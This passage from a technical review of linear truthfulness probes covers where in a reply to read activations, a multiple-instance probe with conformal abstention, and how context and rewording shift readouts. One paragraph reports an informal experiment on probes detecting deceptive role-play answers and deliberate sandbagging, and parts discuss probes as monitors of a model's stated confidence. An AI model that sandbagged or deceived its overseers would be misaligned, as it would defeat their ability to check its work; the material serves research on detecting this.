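| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
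| Math | Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Across ten datasets and four models, probes scored higher at the last answer token than at the end of the reply in 38 of 40 combinations, by 0.09 on average. The two exceptions were the base models on questions about film roles, where probes scored 0.01 and 0.02 lower at the last answer token. Probes also scored higher there than at the first answer token or the token just before the answer. This makes sense because, under causal attention, the activation at the first token of a name such as "Frederick Forsyth" is computed without the rest of the name.

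A probe's AUROC can differ a lot between neighbouring tokens. For Mistral-7B on Winobias, it was 0.65 at the final token of the reply and 0.84 one token earlier. For the same model on film reviews, it was 0.95 at the last answer token and 0.85 at the token after it. Poulis and colleagues found little change when they replaced a colon with a full stop in the same position, so moving the reading by one token can matter more than changing the punctuation mark there. A description of where a probe reads should therefore include whether the final token is a word, a punctuation mark or an end-of-text marker, because "the end of the reply" is not precise enough.

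Probes at the end of the question did fairly well, before the model had written anything. On trivia with Mistral-7B-Instruct, they scored 0.76, compared with 0.71 for probes at the end of the reply. Such a probe estimates how likely the model is to get the question right, and it gives the same score to every answer the model might write. When Orgad and colleagues probed every layer and token, they found a signal that was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the answer, and had a smaller rise near the end.

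A probe at the answer token might also be measuring how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is correct. To test this, the researchers sampled 30 replies to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score. Since all 30 replies answer the same question, its difficulty can't help to choose between them. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chosen replies were right 71% of the time on trivia and 70% on maths. The model's default replies, which take the likeliest token at each step, were right 63% and 55% of the time, and choosing the most frequent answer gave 67% and 57%. When asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the correct answer, Blaenavon, had the highest probe score. With the base version of Mistral-7B, choosing by probe score didn't improve accuracy on trivia (62% compared with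 63%) but raised it from 25% to 60% on maths.

Part of the benefit comes from ignoring irrelevant text, since measures based on the model's output improve in the same way. One such measure is the lowest logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) among the tokens the model wrote. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, this measure had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole reply and 0.75 over the answer tokens alone. In the base model, the lowest token probability within the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, about the same as the probe's 0.84.

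Reading the right token did not make the probes generalize well across datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, it rarely did better than using the lowest logit in the answer as the score. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which counts a reversed ranking as a success. A user who applied the frozen probe without knowing that its ranking was reversed would get worse results than these figures suggest.

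### Where a sentence becomes true or false

To see why the answer token matters, suppose the tokenizer splits "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into one token for each word and one for the full stop.

| Token | What the text has settled so far |
|---|---|
| The, city, of | Nothing, because the sentence has not named a city |
| Riga | The subject, but no claim about it |
| is, in | The kind of claim: a location will follow |
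| Latvia | The claim, provided that the sentence ends here |
| . | The claim, now complete |

A probe gives "The city of Riga is in Latvia." and "The city of Riga is in Estonia." the same scores up to "in". Those scores may still be informative. A model that has learned where Riga is may already be predicting "Latvia" at that point, and a probe could detect that the model has an answer, much as a probe at the end of a question can.

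The claim is not quite settled even at "Latvia", because the sentence could continue as "Latvia's northern neighbour", which would make it false. The definition of exact answer tokens therefore has to ignore later text. The full stop rules out such a continuation, but reading the probe there depends on the model carrying the information forward by one token. If the tokenizer splits a country's name into pieces, the first piece may fit several countries, and the claim is settled only at the last piece.

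In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) call "The city of Riga is in" the pre-actualized part of the sentence and "Latvia." the actualized part. They trained a difference-of-means probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B on the last tokens of city statements, then applied it to every token. The probe gave confident true-or-false readings at words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contained a claim. In one longer text that contained a false statement, changing only the token moved the probe's score from 0.39 ("false") at the statement's full stop to 0.95 ("true") at the question mark that ended the text. They present this as an illustration, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

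### A probe that searches the whole sentence

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that most probes rely on the model carrying information about truth intact to the last token. In ordinary text, nobody marks where a claim starts or ends, so we don't know beforehand which token is informative. They propose sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), a probe that scores every token and learns which ones matter.

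In multiple-instance learning, each training label applies to a group of items, called a bag, instead of a single item. Here the bag is a statement and the items are the activation vectors of its tokens at one layer. A negative bag contains no positive tokens, while a positive bag contains at least one, but the label does not show which tokens are positive. "Sparse" means that only a few tokens in a positive bag are likely to be positive.

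The probe also sorts statements into three classes instead of two, adding "neither" for claims about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made such claims from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their true and false statements are about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean, and about half of them contain "not".

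They train one detector for each class. To train the detector for true statements, they treat true statements as positive bags and all others as negative bags, and proceed in three stages:

1. They fit a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag, only the average is constrained. If one of L tokens scores +1 and the others −1, the average is (2 − L)/L, so this is the minimum the average should reach. For the eight tokens of the sentence about Riga, it is −0.75. The fit allows violations but penalises them.
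2. They use this SVM to score every token in the positive bags. A token keeps a positive label only if its score is in the top share η, a setting chosen by the experimenter, and it belongs to the actualized part. In the example, only "Latvia" and the full stop can qualify. All other tokens become negative.
3. They discard the bags and train an ordinary SVM on the relabelled tokens.

The detectors for false statements and for "neither" work the same way. A final step rescales the three scores to z_true, z_false and z_neither and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

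p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

The second stage of sAwMIL uses the known position of the answer, so its selection of informative tokens is not fully automatic. This position is easy to mark in training sentences built from a fixed pattern. The advantage comes when someone applies the trained probe to text with no marked answer.

### When the probe abstains

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a rule for when the probe should give no verdict. It uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For each candidate label y, they compute how poorly it fits:

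misfit(y) = (1 − (p_y − the highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

Suppose the probe gives a claim 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfit is 0.25 for true, 0.75 for false and 0.8 for neither. The researchers also compute the misfit of the correct label for each statement in a separate calibration set. They keep a label for the claim if more than about 10% of the calibration statements have a misfit at least as large. If 30% have a misfit of 0.25 or more but only 4% reach 0.75, only "true" remains, and it becomes the verdict. If 12% reach 0.75, "false" remains as well and the probe abstains. It also abstains if no label remains.

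The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new statements come from the same source as the calibration set. The 90% is an average over all sets, including those with several labels, so sets with only one label can be correct less often. If a new template or topic breaks the condition, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also does not make the probabilities calibrated.

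### Comparison with last-token probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probes on all 48 combinations of the three datasets and 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if predictions are no better than random.

The probe that came closest to sAwMIL was a three-class SVM trained only on last tokens. The two performed about equally well when both read just the last token. When the researchers scored every token and used the highest score, the SVM got worse while sAwMIL stayed about the same, and sAwMIL did better in 46 of the 48 combinations. In the other two, both on word definitions, the results were close.

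In sentences of this form, the last token comes directly after the answer, and a probe trained on that token reads the information well, so these results do not show that the last token lacks it. The SVM's decline shows how a frozen probe gets worse when it is applied to token positions absent from its training data. This problem affects a monitor that scans running text, but not one that reads a fixed position.

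Three probes trained only to separate true from false did worse: a difference-of-means probe, the classifier of Bürger and colleagues, and a supervised form of principal component analysis (a method that finds the main directions of variation). Each had a conformal rule that let it abstain, which counted as "neither". All three performed moderately well on last tokens and much worse when they scored every token. They often classified statements about invented names as true or false with high confidence. The same could happen with a claim about a real but obscure town.

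The option to abstain has a large effect on the scores. On datasets other than the one it was trained on, sAwMIL's average MCC over all test statements was 0.63 after training on cities, 0.76 after medicines and 0.81 after word definitions. Counting only the statements on which the probe gave a verdict raised the averages to 0.82, 0.88 and 0.86. The competing SVM had no conformal rule, so part of sAwMIL's advantage in transfer may come from skipping difficult cases.

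A detector for the third class, "neither", may respond to unfamiliar strings of letters rather than to a lack of knowledge if it is trained on invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that statements with invented names are stand-ins and need further validation. They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, which they take as evidence that truth and falsehood do not lie on a single axis. But the design also favors this result, because each detector must reject invented names as well as the opposite truth value. With three equally distant classes, the cosine between any two such directions would be about −0.5, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1.

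To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers added them to the activation at the last token before the answer (in the sentence about Riga, "in"). They compared how much this changed the probability of the correct continuation and of a random continuation of the same length. The difference, in units of residual standard deviation, was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for the classifier of Bürger and colleagues and 0.16 for the difference of means. So a direction learned from last tokens can influence the answer almost as strongly as one learned by searching the sentence, even though it is less reliable for reading other tokens.

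### Averages and maxima

An experimenter who does not want to pick a token can combine several. With mean pooling, the probe reads the average of the activation vectors. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging the logits of the single tokens:

w·(mean of h − m) + b = mean of (w·(h − m) + b)

When a probe averages over every token, a single answer token has a weight of 1/8 in an eight-token sentence and 1/200 in a 200-token reply. The rest of the score comes from the surrounding text, including its style and format. If those differ between true and false items in the training data, the probe can learn those differences instead of truth.

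Maximum pooling takes the highest score of any token, so irrelevant text does not dilute a strong signal. But longer texts tend to score higher, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. If each irrelevant token had an independent 1% chance of scoring above 0.9, at least one would do so in about 10% of ten-token sentences and 87% of 200-token replies. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but any probe that occasionally gives irrelevant tokens high scores has this problem.

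Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared maximum pooling with reading the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using one layer slightly before the middle of each model. They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA questions followed by ready-made true and false answers, and sentiment on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. The last token separated the classes better in all three models and for both concepts. The TruthfulQA texts end with the answer, so this result agrees with the finding that the end of an answer is a good place to read. The experiment did not cover replies that continue after the answer, where Orgad and colleagues found that the last token did poorly.

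Whether a template appears to help or hurt a probe can depend on how the tokens are combined. In a small, informal experiment from 2026, the experimenter trained probes on 287 role-play replies, labelled honest or deceptive, and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately wrong (sandbagging). The experimenter then replaced each answer with a fixed sentence that named only the chosen option, and kept the original label. This raised the AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 with mean pooling over the whole reply, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 for a separate probe that averaged only the last four tokens.

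This evidence is thin. The main test used one 3-billion-parameter model and one replacement sentence, and the probes targeted deception, not truth. The replacement also deleted the reasoning that had justified the labels. In an earlier trial with a Gemma model, the effect under whole-reply pooling was close to zero. Still, anyone who reports that a template raises or lowers a probe's performance should also report which tokens the probe averaged.

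### Which position suits which text

For a short statement, the last token of the prompt is a good choice if the statement ends there. If other text follows, the equivalent position is the statement's full stop. A probe should read the same kind of token in use as in training, because moving the position by one token can change the AUROC by 0.1 or more, even after refitting.

For a free-form answer, the evidence best supports reading the last token of the exact answer, and the token after it is usually almost as good. This requires an extra step to find the answer, and mistakes in that step lead to mistakes in the probe's readout. Reading at the answer also helps when the model states its confidence afterwards, because causal attention keeps the later statement out of the activation there. A probe at the end of the reply reads an activation that can include the words "I am 90% sure", so it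 may partly repeat the stated confidence it is supposed to check.

For a long chain of reasoning, the best position depends on what the user wants to know. If the question is whether the final answer is right, the results on free-form replies suggest reading the last token of that answer. The nearest case in the data of Orgad and colleagues is the maths word problems, where probes scored 0.92 to 0.96 at the last answer token, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 at the end of the reply. The models that wrote those replies were not trained to reason at length, so the advantage may differ in a chain of several thousand tokens.

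To find where the reasoning went wrong, a probe should read the end of each step, not just the end of the chain, and learn from labels for each step. Such scores do not necessarily predict the outcome, as Goel and colleagues found with their arithmetic problems. Pooling over the whole chain is the riskiest choice. Under maximum pooling, a probe for errors could give the whole chain a high score because of one wrong intermediate result, even if the model corrects it two lines later. Under mean pooling over 2,000 tokens, the final answer token would contribute only 1/2,000 of the score.

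## Claims preceded by supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences

The text before a claim can change the probe's readout for that claim, even when the layer, the token and the claim's wording stay the same. Some of this change is appropriate. A probe should give "In New York, days are shortest in December" a higher score when it follows the statement that December is a winter month in New York, but a preceding line of random letters should not change the score.

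In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of change in Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b, one of them instruction-tuned. These models date from 2023 and early 2024.

### Premises and hypotheses

The probe scores a claim, called the hypothesis, which comes after other sentences, called the premises. One set of hypotheses comes from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with the facts needed to answer them. Each prompt gives a question with two options, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. It then states some premises, such as 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct.' It ends with a hypothesis, such as 'Answering the question with "(B) June" is correct.' The premises are facts that entail the hypothesis with the right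 answer and contradict the one with the wrong answer.

To deny a premise or a hypothesis, the researchers change "correct" to "incorrect". They compare five conditions:

- No premise.
- Affirmed premise: the facts, each followed by "is correct".
- Denied premise: the same facts, each followed by "is incorrect".
- Unrelated premise: facts that EntailmentBank lists as distractors for the question.
- Corrupted premise: the facts with random letters in place of the real ones, so that "Fog is made of water droplets." becomes "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk."

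The second dataset, SNLI, consists of sentences about pictures that the model isn't given. A premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. In the unrelated and corrupted conditions, the prompt presents the premise as a description of a different picture.

The probes read the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect". For each hypothesis, the researchers score both the affirmed and the denied version and combine the two scores:

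p = ½ · (1 + score of affirmed version − score of denied version)

If some context raises both scores by the same amount, p does not change. A monitor that scores only one version of a claim cannot cancel out such a shift, so context could affect its readouts more than it did in the study. The researchers also rescaled the probes so that their readouts without a premise had the same variance, so a readout of 0.78 in this study is not an estimate that 78% of such claims are true.

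They trained some probes on hypotheses without premises and others on hypotheses with affirmed premises, then froze each probe and applied it to all five conditions.

### Four error scores

Let p₀ be the readout with no premise, p₊ with the affirmed premise, p₋ with the denied one, p_u with the unrelated one and p_c with the corrupted one. The premise effect is

PE = p₊ − p₀

The error scores express other changes as multiples of this effect:

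- E1 = |p_c − p₀| / |PE|
- E2 = |p_u − p₀| / |PE|
- E3 = max((p₋ − p₀) / PE, 0)
- E4 = |p₋ − p₊| / |PE|

E1 and E2 penalise any change in the readout after text irrelevant to the hypothesis. A score of 0 means the text had no effect, and 1 means it changed the readout as much as the real premise did.

E3 and E4 concern denied premises, and each tests a different reasonable way for a model to handle them. If the model follows the prompt, and affirming a premise raises the readout, then denying the premise should lower the readout or leave it unchanged, so E3 penalises a rise. If the model evaluates the premise independently of the prompt, it should treat "December is during the winter for New York" as true whether the prompt calls it correct or incorrect, so E4 penalises any difference between the two cases.

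No probe with a premise effect can score 0 on both. Write r for (p₋ − p₀)/PE, the effect of denying the premise relative to the effect of affirming it. Then E3 = max(r, 0) and E4 = |r − 1|. E3 is zero only if r is 0 or less, while E4 is zero only if r is 1. The sum of the two scores is at least 1, as these made-up readouts show for p₀ = 0.50 and p₊ = 0.80:

| Readout after denial (p₋) | r | E3 | E4 | Sum |
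|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Schouten and colleagues mark the lowest sum as the best result, but this penalizes a model that accepts premises as stated. By the laws of probability, if learning that a premise is true makes a hypothesis more likely, learning that it is false must make the hypothesis less likely. A model that followed this rule would produce the first row's pattern, with a sum above 1. The last row fits neither way of reading, because denying a supporting premise raises the readout even more than affirming it.

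### Readouts from Llama2-7b

The table shows the logistic-regression probes for Llama2-7b on EntailmentBank, each at its most accurate layer.

| | Probe trained without premises (layer 16) | Probe trained with premises (layer 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Mean readout, no premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Supporting premise, affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premise, denied | 0.59 | 0.60 |
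| Contradicting premise, denied | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premise, affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| E1 (corrupted) | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| E2 (unrelated) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| E3 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| E4 | 1.36 | 1.16 |

The probe trained without premises responds to them anyway. Its mean readout moves from 0.50 to 0.78 when the premises support the answer and to 0.24 when they contradict it. Since its training data contained no premises, the direction it learned must also carry information from the context. Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama2-7b where a probe was accurate but insensitive to premises, so changing the layer would not give a readout of what the model held true before it read the context. (The 0.50 is a single average over right and wrong answers. The probe may already have scored right answers higher without a premise, in which case the premise accounts for only part of the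 move to 0.78.)

The same probe also responds to text that should not matter. Random letters changed the readout as much as the relevant facts did (E1 of 1.04), and unrelated facts changed it nearly as much (E2 of 0.90). These scores are trimmed averages of ratios, so claims with a small premise effect weigh heavily in them. If the real premise moves a readout by 0.02 and random letters move it by 0.10, that claim contributes an E1 of 5.

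Neither kind of irrelevant text is an ideal test. Random letters are certainly uninformative, but users seldom put them in a prompt. The unrelated facts are more realistic, but some are partly relevant. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, the distractors include "Clouds / dusts block visible light", and a small change in the readout after that sentence might be justified.

Training with premises halves E1, the error score for random letters, to 0.52 and lowers E2, the score for unrelated facts, to 0.58. Part of this improvement arises because the new probe responds more strongly to the real premise, which increases the denominator of both scores. The mean readouts suggest typical premise effects of about 0.27 for the old probe and 0.41 for the new one. Multiplying these effects by the error scores gives a rough estimate that random letters moved the old probe's readouts by about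 0.28 and the new probe's by 0.21, while unrelated facts moved both by about 0.24. The new probe's readouts distinguish evidence from irrelevant text better, but they may be nearly as unstable as the old probe's when irrelevant text precedes a claim.

The model's own output layer, used instead of a probe, gave an E1 of 0.96 and an E2 of 0.90, so the probes are not the only source of the problem. The larger model, Llama2-13b, did not reliably do better. Its logistic probe had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45 when trained without premises, and 0.54 and 0.48 when trained with them.

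On the picture descriptions, denying a premise had surprisingly little effect. For Llama2-7b and a logistic probe trained with premises, the mean readout was 0.90 after a supporting description that the prompt called correct and 0.81 after one that it called incorrect. The readout probably rose because the premise and the hypothesis share a topic, as "children in water" and "wet children" do, and the word "incorrect" had little influence. Early-layer probes make a similar mistake with negated city facts. E4 was only 0.28, but this doesn't suggest, as it normally would, that the model evaluates premises independently of the prompt, because without the picture it has no basis for rejecting the denial.

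### Choosing a layer for consistency

For each probe, Schouten and colleagues report the layer where it is most accurate and the layer where it has the best average rank on the error scores. The table compares these two layers for the logistic probes in both Llama 2 models.

| Model and data | Training premises | Most accurate layer: accuracy, E1 | Most consistent layer: accuracy, E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
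| 7B, EntailmentBank | No | Layer 16: 0.93, 1.04 | Layer 14: 0.92, 0.89 |
| 7B, EntailmentBank | Yes | Layer 18: 0.96, 0.52 | Layer 14: 0.95, 0.43 |
| 7B, SNLI | No | Layer 15: 0.84, 0.99 | Layer 22: 0.73, 1.04 |
| 7B, SNLI | Yes | Layer 21: 0.94, 0.57 | Layer 12: 0.93, 0.50 |
| 13B, EntailmentBank | No | Layer 17: 0.93, 1.80 | Layer 9: 0.63, 1.04 |
| 13B, EntailmentBank | Yes | Layer 17: 0.98, 0.54 | Layer 15: 0.97, 0.56 |
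| 13B, SNLI | No | Layer 23: 0.93, 0.53 | Layer 27: 0.91, 0.61 |
| 13B, SNLI | Yes | Layer 17: 0.98, 0.52 | Layer 14: 0.97, 0.37 |

In five of the eight rows, choosing the more consistent layer lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and in four of those five it also lowers E1. That loss of accuracy is worth accepting for a probe that will be used in varied contexts. In the other three rows, all for probes trained without premises, accuracy falls by 2, 11 and 30 points. The worst case is layer 9 of the 13B model, where the probe hardly works. Its mean readout there is 0.56 with a supporting premise and 0.42 with a contradicting one. Anyone who selects a layer this way should therefore set a minimum accuracy first.

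The selected layer also depends on which probes are included in the ranking. For the second row, it is layer 14 in the paper's main table, which leaves out the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, and layer 22 in a fuller table that includes it.

### Warranted and unwarranted changes

A change in readout is warranted if the new text is evidence for or against the claim, and unwarranted if the text has no bearing on it. A probe used to check stated confidence has to allow warranted changes, because the model states its confidence after reading the same context. Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer, then states 90% after reading a reliable document that confirms it. The readout should rise too. If the probe ignored the document, or the developer treated every change in readout as a fault, the check would wrongly flag a justified update.

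If irrelevant text can move a readout by 0.2, a gap of 0.2 between the readout and the model's stated confidence is not evidence of a problem. A developer could estimate how much irrelevant text moves the readout by placing several irrelevant passages before the same claim. If the readout is 0.70 for the claim alone and 0.61, 0.74 and 0.79 after three such passages, a stated confidence of 75% is compatible with the probe, but 95% is not.

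A constant correction would remove these changes only if irrelevant text shifted the readouts for all claims in the same direction. E1 and E2 don't show whether it did, because they use absolute values.

Relevant but false text is harder to classify. If a document wrongly denies that December is in winter in New York, the readout for a claim about what follows from the document should change with it, but the readout for a claim about the real New York should change only as far as the document is credible. Stated confidence usually concerns the second kind of claim. E3 and E4 describe the two responses without settling which is right. In the later layers of OLMo-7b, the instruction-tuned version tended to take premises at face value more than the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even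 ones it would otherwise represent as false. An unsupported assertion in a prompt might then raise both the readout and the stated confidence, and the check would miss the error. The same question arises when a user disputes an answer, which *Not One Belief* (2026) studies with a frozen probe.

An intervention in Llama2-13b provides evidence that some of the context effect reflects inference from the premise. The intervention left the text unchanged but shifted the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction, in layers 8 to 14. Readouts then fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premises entailed, and rose for hypotheses that they contradicted. Directions from logistic regression had a smaller effect than those from the difference of means. So the model uses the represented truth of one sentence when it processes the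 next, and a probe that never responded to context would miss this part of the computation.

### Longer contexts and newer models

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied context in four newer models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. Their contexts are also longer, with averages from 51 to 658 words. The contexts include fact-checking evidence, film synopses, legal texts and passages written to agree or conflict with what a model already knows.

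For each statement, the researchers told the model either to support or to refute it, with and without the context. They copied the activation at the last token of each of the four prompts. The truth vector v is the activation before the true completion minus the activation before the false one. They then compared v_c, the vector with context, and v_n, the vector without it, on two measures:

θ = arccos( v_c·v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|) )

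relative magnitude = |v_c|² / |v_n|²

θ is the angle by which context rotates the vector. A relative magnitude above 1 means context moves the true and false completions further apart. Because the lengths are squared, a value of 1.18 means the vector is about 9% longer.

In early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles. In Llama and Mistral, the angle between them began to shrink around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle stayed about the same for most datasets, but it rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for political fact-checks and for passages that contradicted the model's knowledge. It never reached zero. A frozen probe would probably work best with added context in the middle layers, where the vectors are most alike, but Adarsh and colleagues did not test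 this.

The paper also compares relevant context with five kinds of irrelevant text: random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs and contexts belonging to other statements. With eight sets of statements, this makes 40 comparisons per model. The table shows how many of these differences had p < 0.05 at the final layer.

| Model | Relative magnitude with relevant context | Sets with magnitude significantly above 1 | Relevant text rotates the vector more | Relevant text lengthens the vector more |
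|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.01 to 1.34 | 7 of 8 | 24 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.85 to 1.18 | 3 of 8 | 27 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 to 1.13 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.95 to 1.26 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Adarsh and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish relevant from irrelevant text mainly by rotation, and smaller ones by magnitude. The counts only partly support this. Magnitude distinguishes the two kinds of text in most comparisons for all four models, so the large and small models differ only in rotation. The researchers suggest that larger models have more dimensions in which to keep different contexts apart. But the four models come from four different families, so the difference might come from training instead of size.

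Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge had the clearest effect. In Llama, they rotated the vector 13° to 22° more than irrelevant text did. But in many other comparisons, irrelevant text rotated the vector at least as much as relevant text did. For statements about films, a random Wikipedia paragraph rotated Qwen's vector 12° more than the film's synopsis did.

These results broadly support the earlier finding that context, even when irrelevant, changes how models represent true and false statements, and they extend it to newer models. They do not show that unwarranted changes in readout are as large as those in Llama 2, because the researchers computed new vectors for every context, much as one would refit a probe, and did not measure how a frozen probe's score changes. A wide angle alone is also weak evidence that the scores differ, as with the templates of Poulis and colleagues.

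Another limitation of the two measures is that they do not depend on which completion is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both v_c and v_n, but would not change the angle between them or the ratio of their lengths. The measures describe how context changes the difference between the model's activations when it is about to support a statement and when it is about to refute it. Adarsh and colleagues also trained probes on the same activations and found that they could classify truth, most accurately in the middle layers, so the activations do contain information about truth. But the angles could reflect the reply the model is about to give as much as whether it represents the statement as true.

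The choice of statements adds some uncertainty because the researchers kept only those for which the model followed the instruction in all four prompts. With context, Llama followed the instruction for 51% of the prompts in the set with contradicting passages and 41% in the set with agreeing ones, so the results for these sets leave out many of the original statements.

Because the angle θ does not depend on labels, a developer could compute it for a new statement without knowing whether the statement is true. Adarsh and colleagues propose using θ to check retrieved documents, since an unusually large angle in the later layers may mean that a document conflicts with what the model has learned. This could help to tell a warranted change from an unwarranted one, but a large angle alone would not identify a conflict, because the angle also rose in the later layers for the political fact-checks.

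## The same claim in different words

Rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the readout. Yet the readout from Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.05 when "basketball player" became "basketeer". Later researchers have tested rewording on thousands of claims, but most measured only how well a probe still ranks true claims above false ones, not how much the readout for a single claim changes.

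### Typos, Yoda speak and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Patrick Haller and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. They used Azaria and Mitchell's True-False sentences, along with pairs of questions and ready-made answers from TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (school science) and MMLU (exam questions). They changed the text in five ways:

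- Typos: one to five characters changed, deleted or inserted at random.
- Punctuation noise: a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Yoda speak: unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Machine translation into French or Spanish.
- Negation, which reverses the truth value, so the label changes too.

To compare these changes on one scale, the researchers computed each text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts its N tokens:

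perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. Haller and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike the training data. They checked this with OLMo, whose training data is public. Higher-perplexity versions of the True-False sentences tended to contain six-token sequences that were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69).

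They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the final token's activation. They also used P(True), which needs no probe. Its prompt shows six solved examples and asks whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. They refitted the probes to each version of the text, so a fall in AUROC can't come from a mismatch between training and test wording.

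With Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False sentences, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slope of AUROC against average perplexity.

| Model | Neural probe, True-False | P(True), True-False | Neural probe, MMLU | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
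| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 | −1.46 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The models' own judgments, as measured by P(True), therefore degraded as well, except in the Gemma models, where the slopes are close to zero or too uncertain to interpret. The models were judging ready-made statements and answers, and Haller and colleagues did not ask them to answer reworded questions. They repeated the MMLU analysis using only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in the usual wording, and the slopes were at least as steep as for all questions. A model that answers a question correctly in its familiar wording may still represent the truth of an answer less clearly when the wording changes.

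The slopes are a poor guide to which model is most robust. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* calls them standardized, but some are below −1, which is impossible if both variables are standardized, so part of the original scale must remain. If the perplexities kept their scale, a model whose perplexity rises sharply with each typo would get a flat slope even if its AUROC fell as much as other models'. This could explain why slopes differ tenfold between models but are similar for the probe and P(True) within most models. It would also weaken the finding that the 70-billion-parameter Llama has the least robust representations.

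Perplexity doesn't explain the effect of every change in wording. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered the probes' AUROC more than the other changes did. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUROC, although it lowered P(True). So the model may still encode the information when frozen probes give negated facts inverted scores.

Some of the changes may also alter the meaning. For example, a typo can turn the name of a real town into one that doesn't exist. A stray punctuation mark at the end also changes the token that the probe reads. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of noise is unrealistic. They did not test natural paraphrases because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but make the text unfamiliar. They measured only how claims ranked relative to one another.

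### A near-perfect probe that fails on paraphrases

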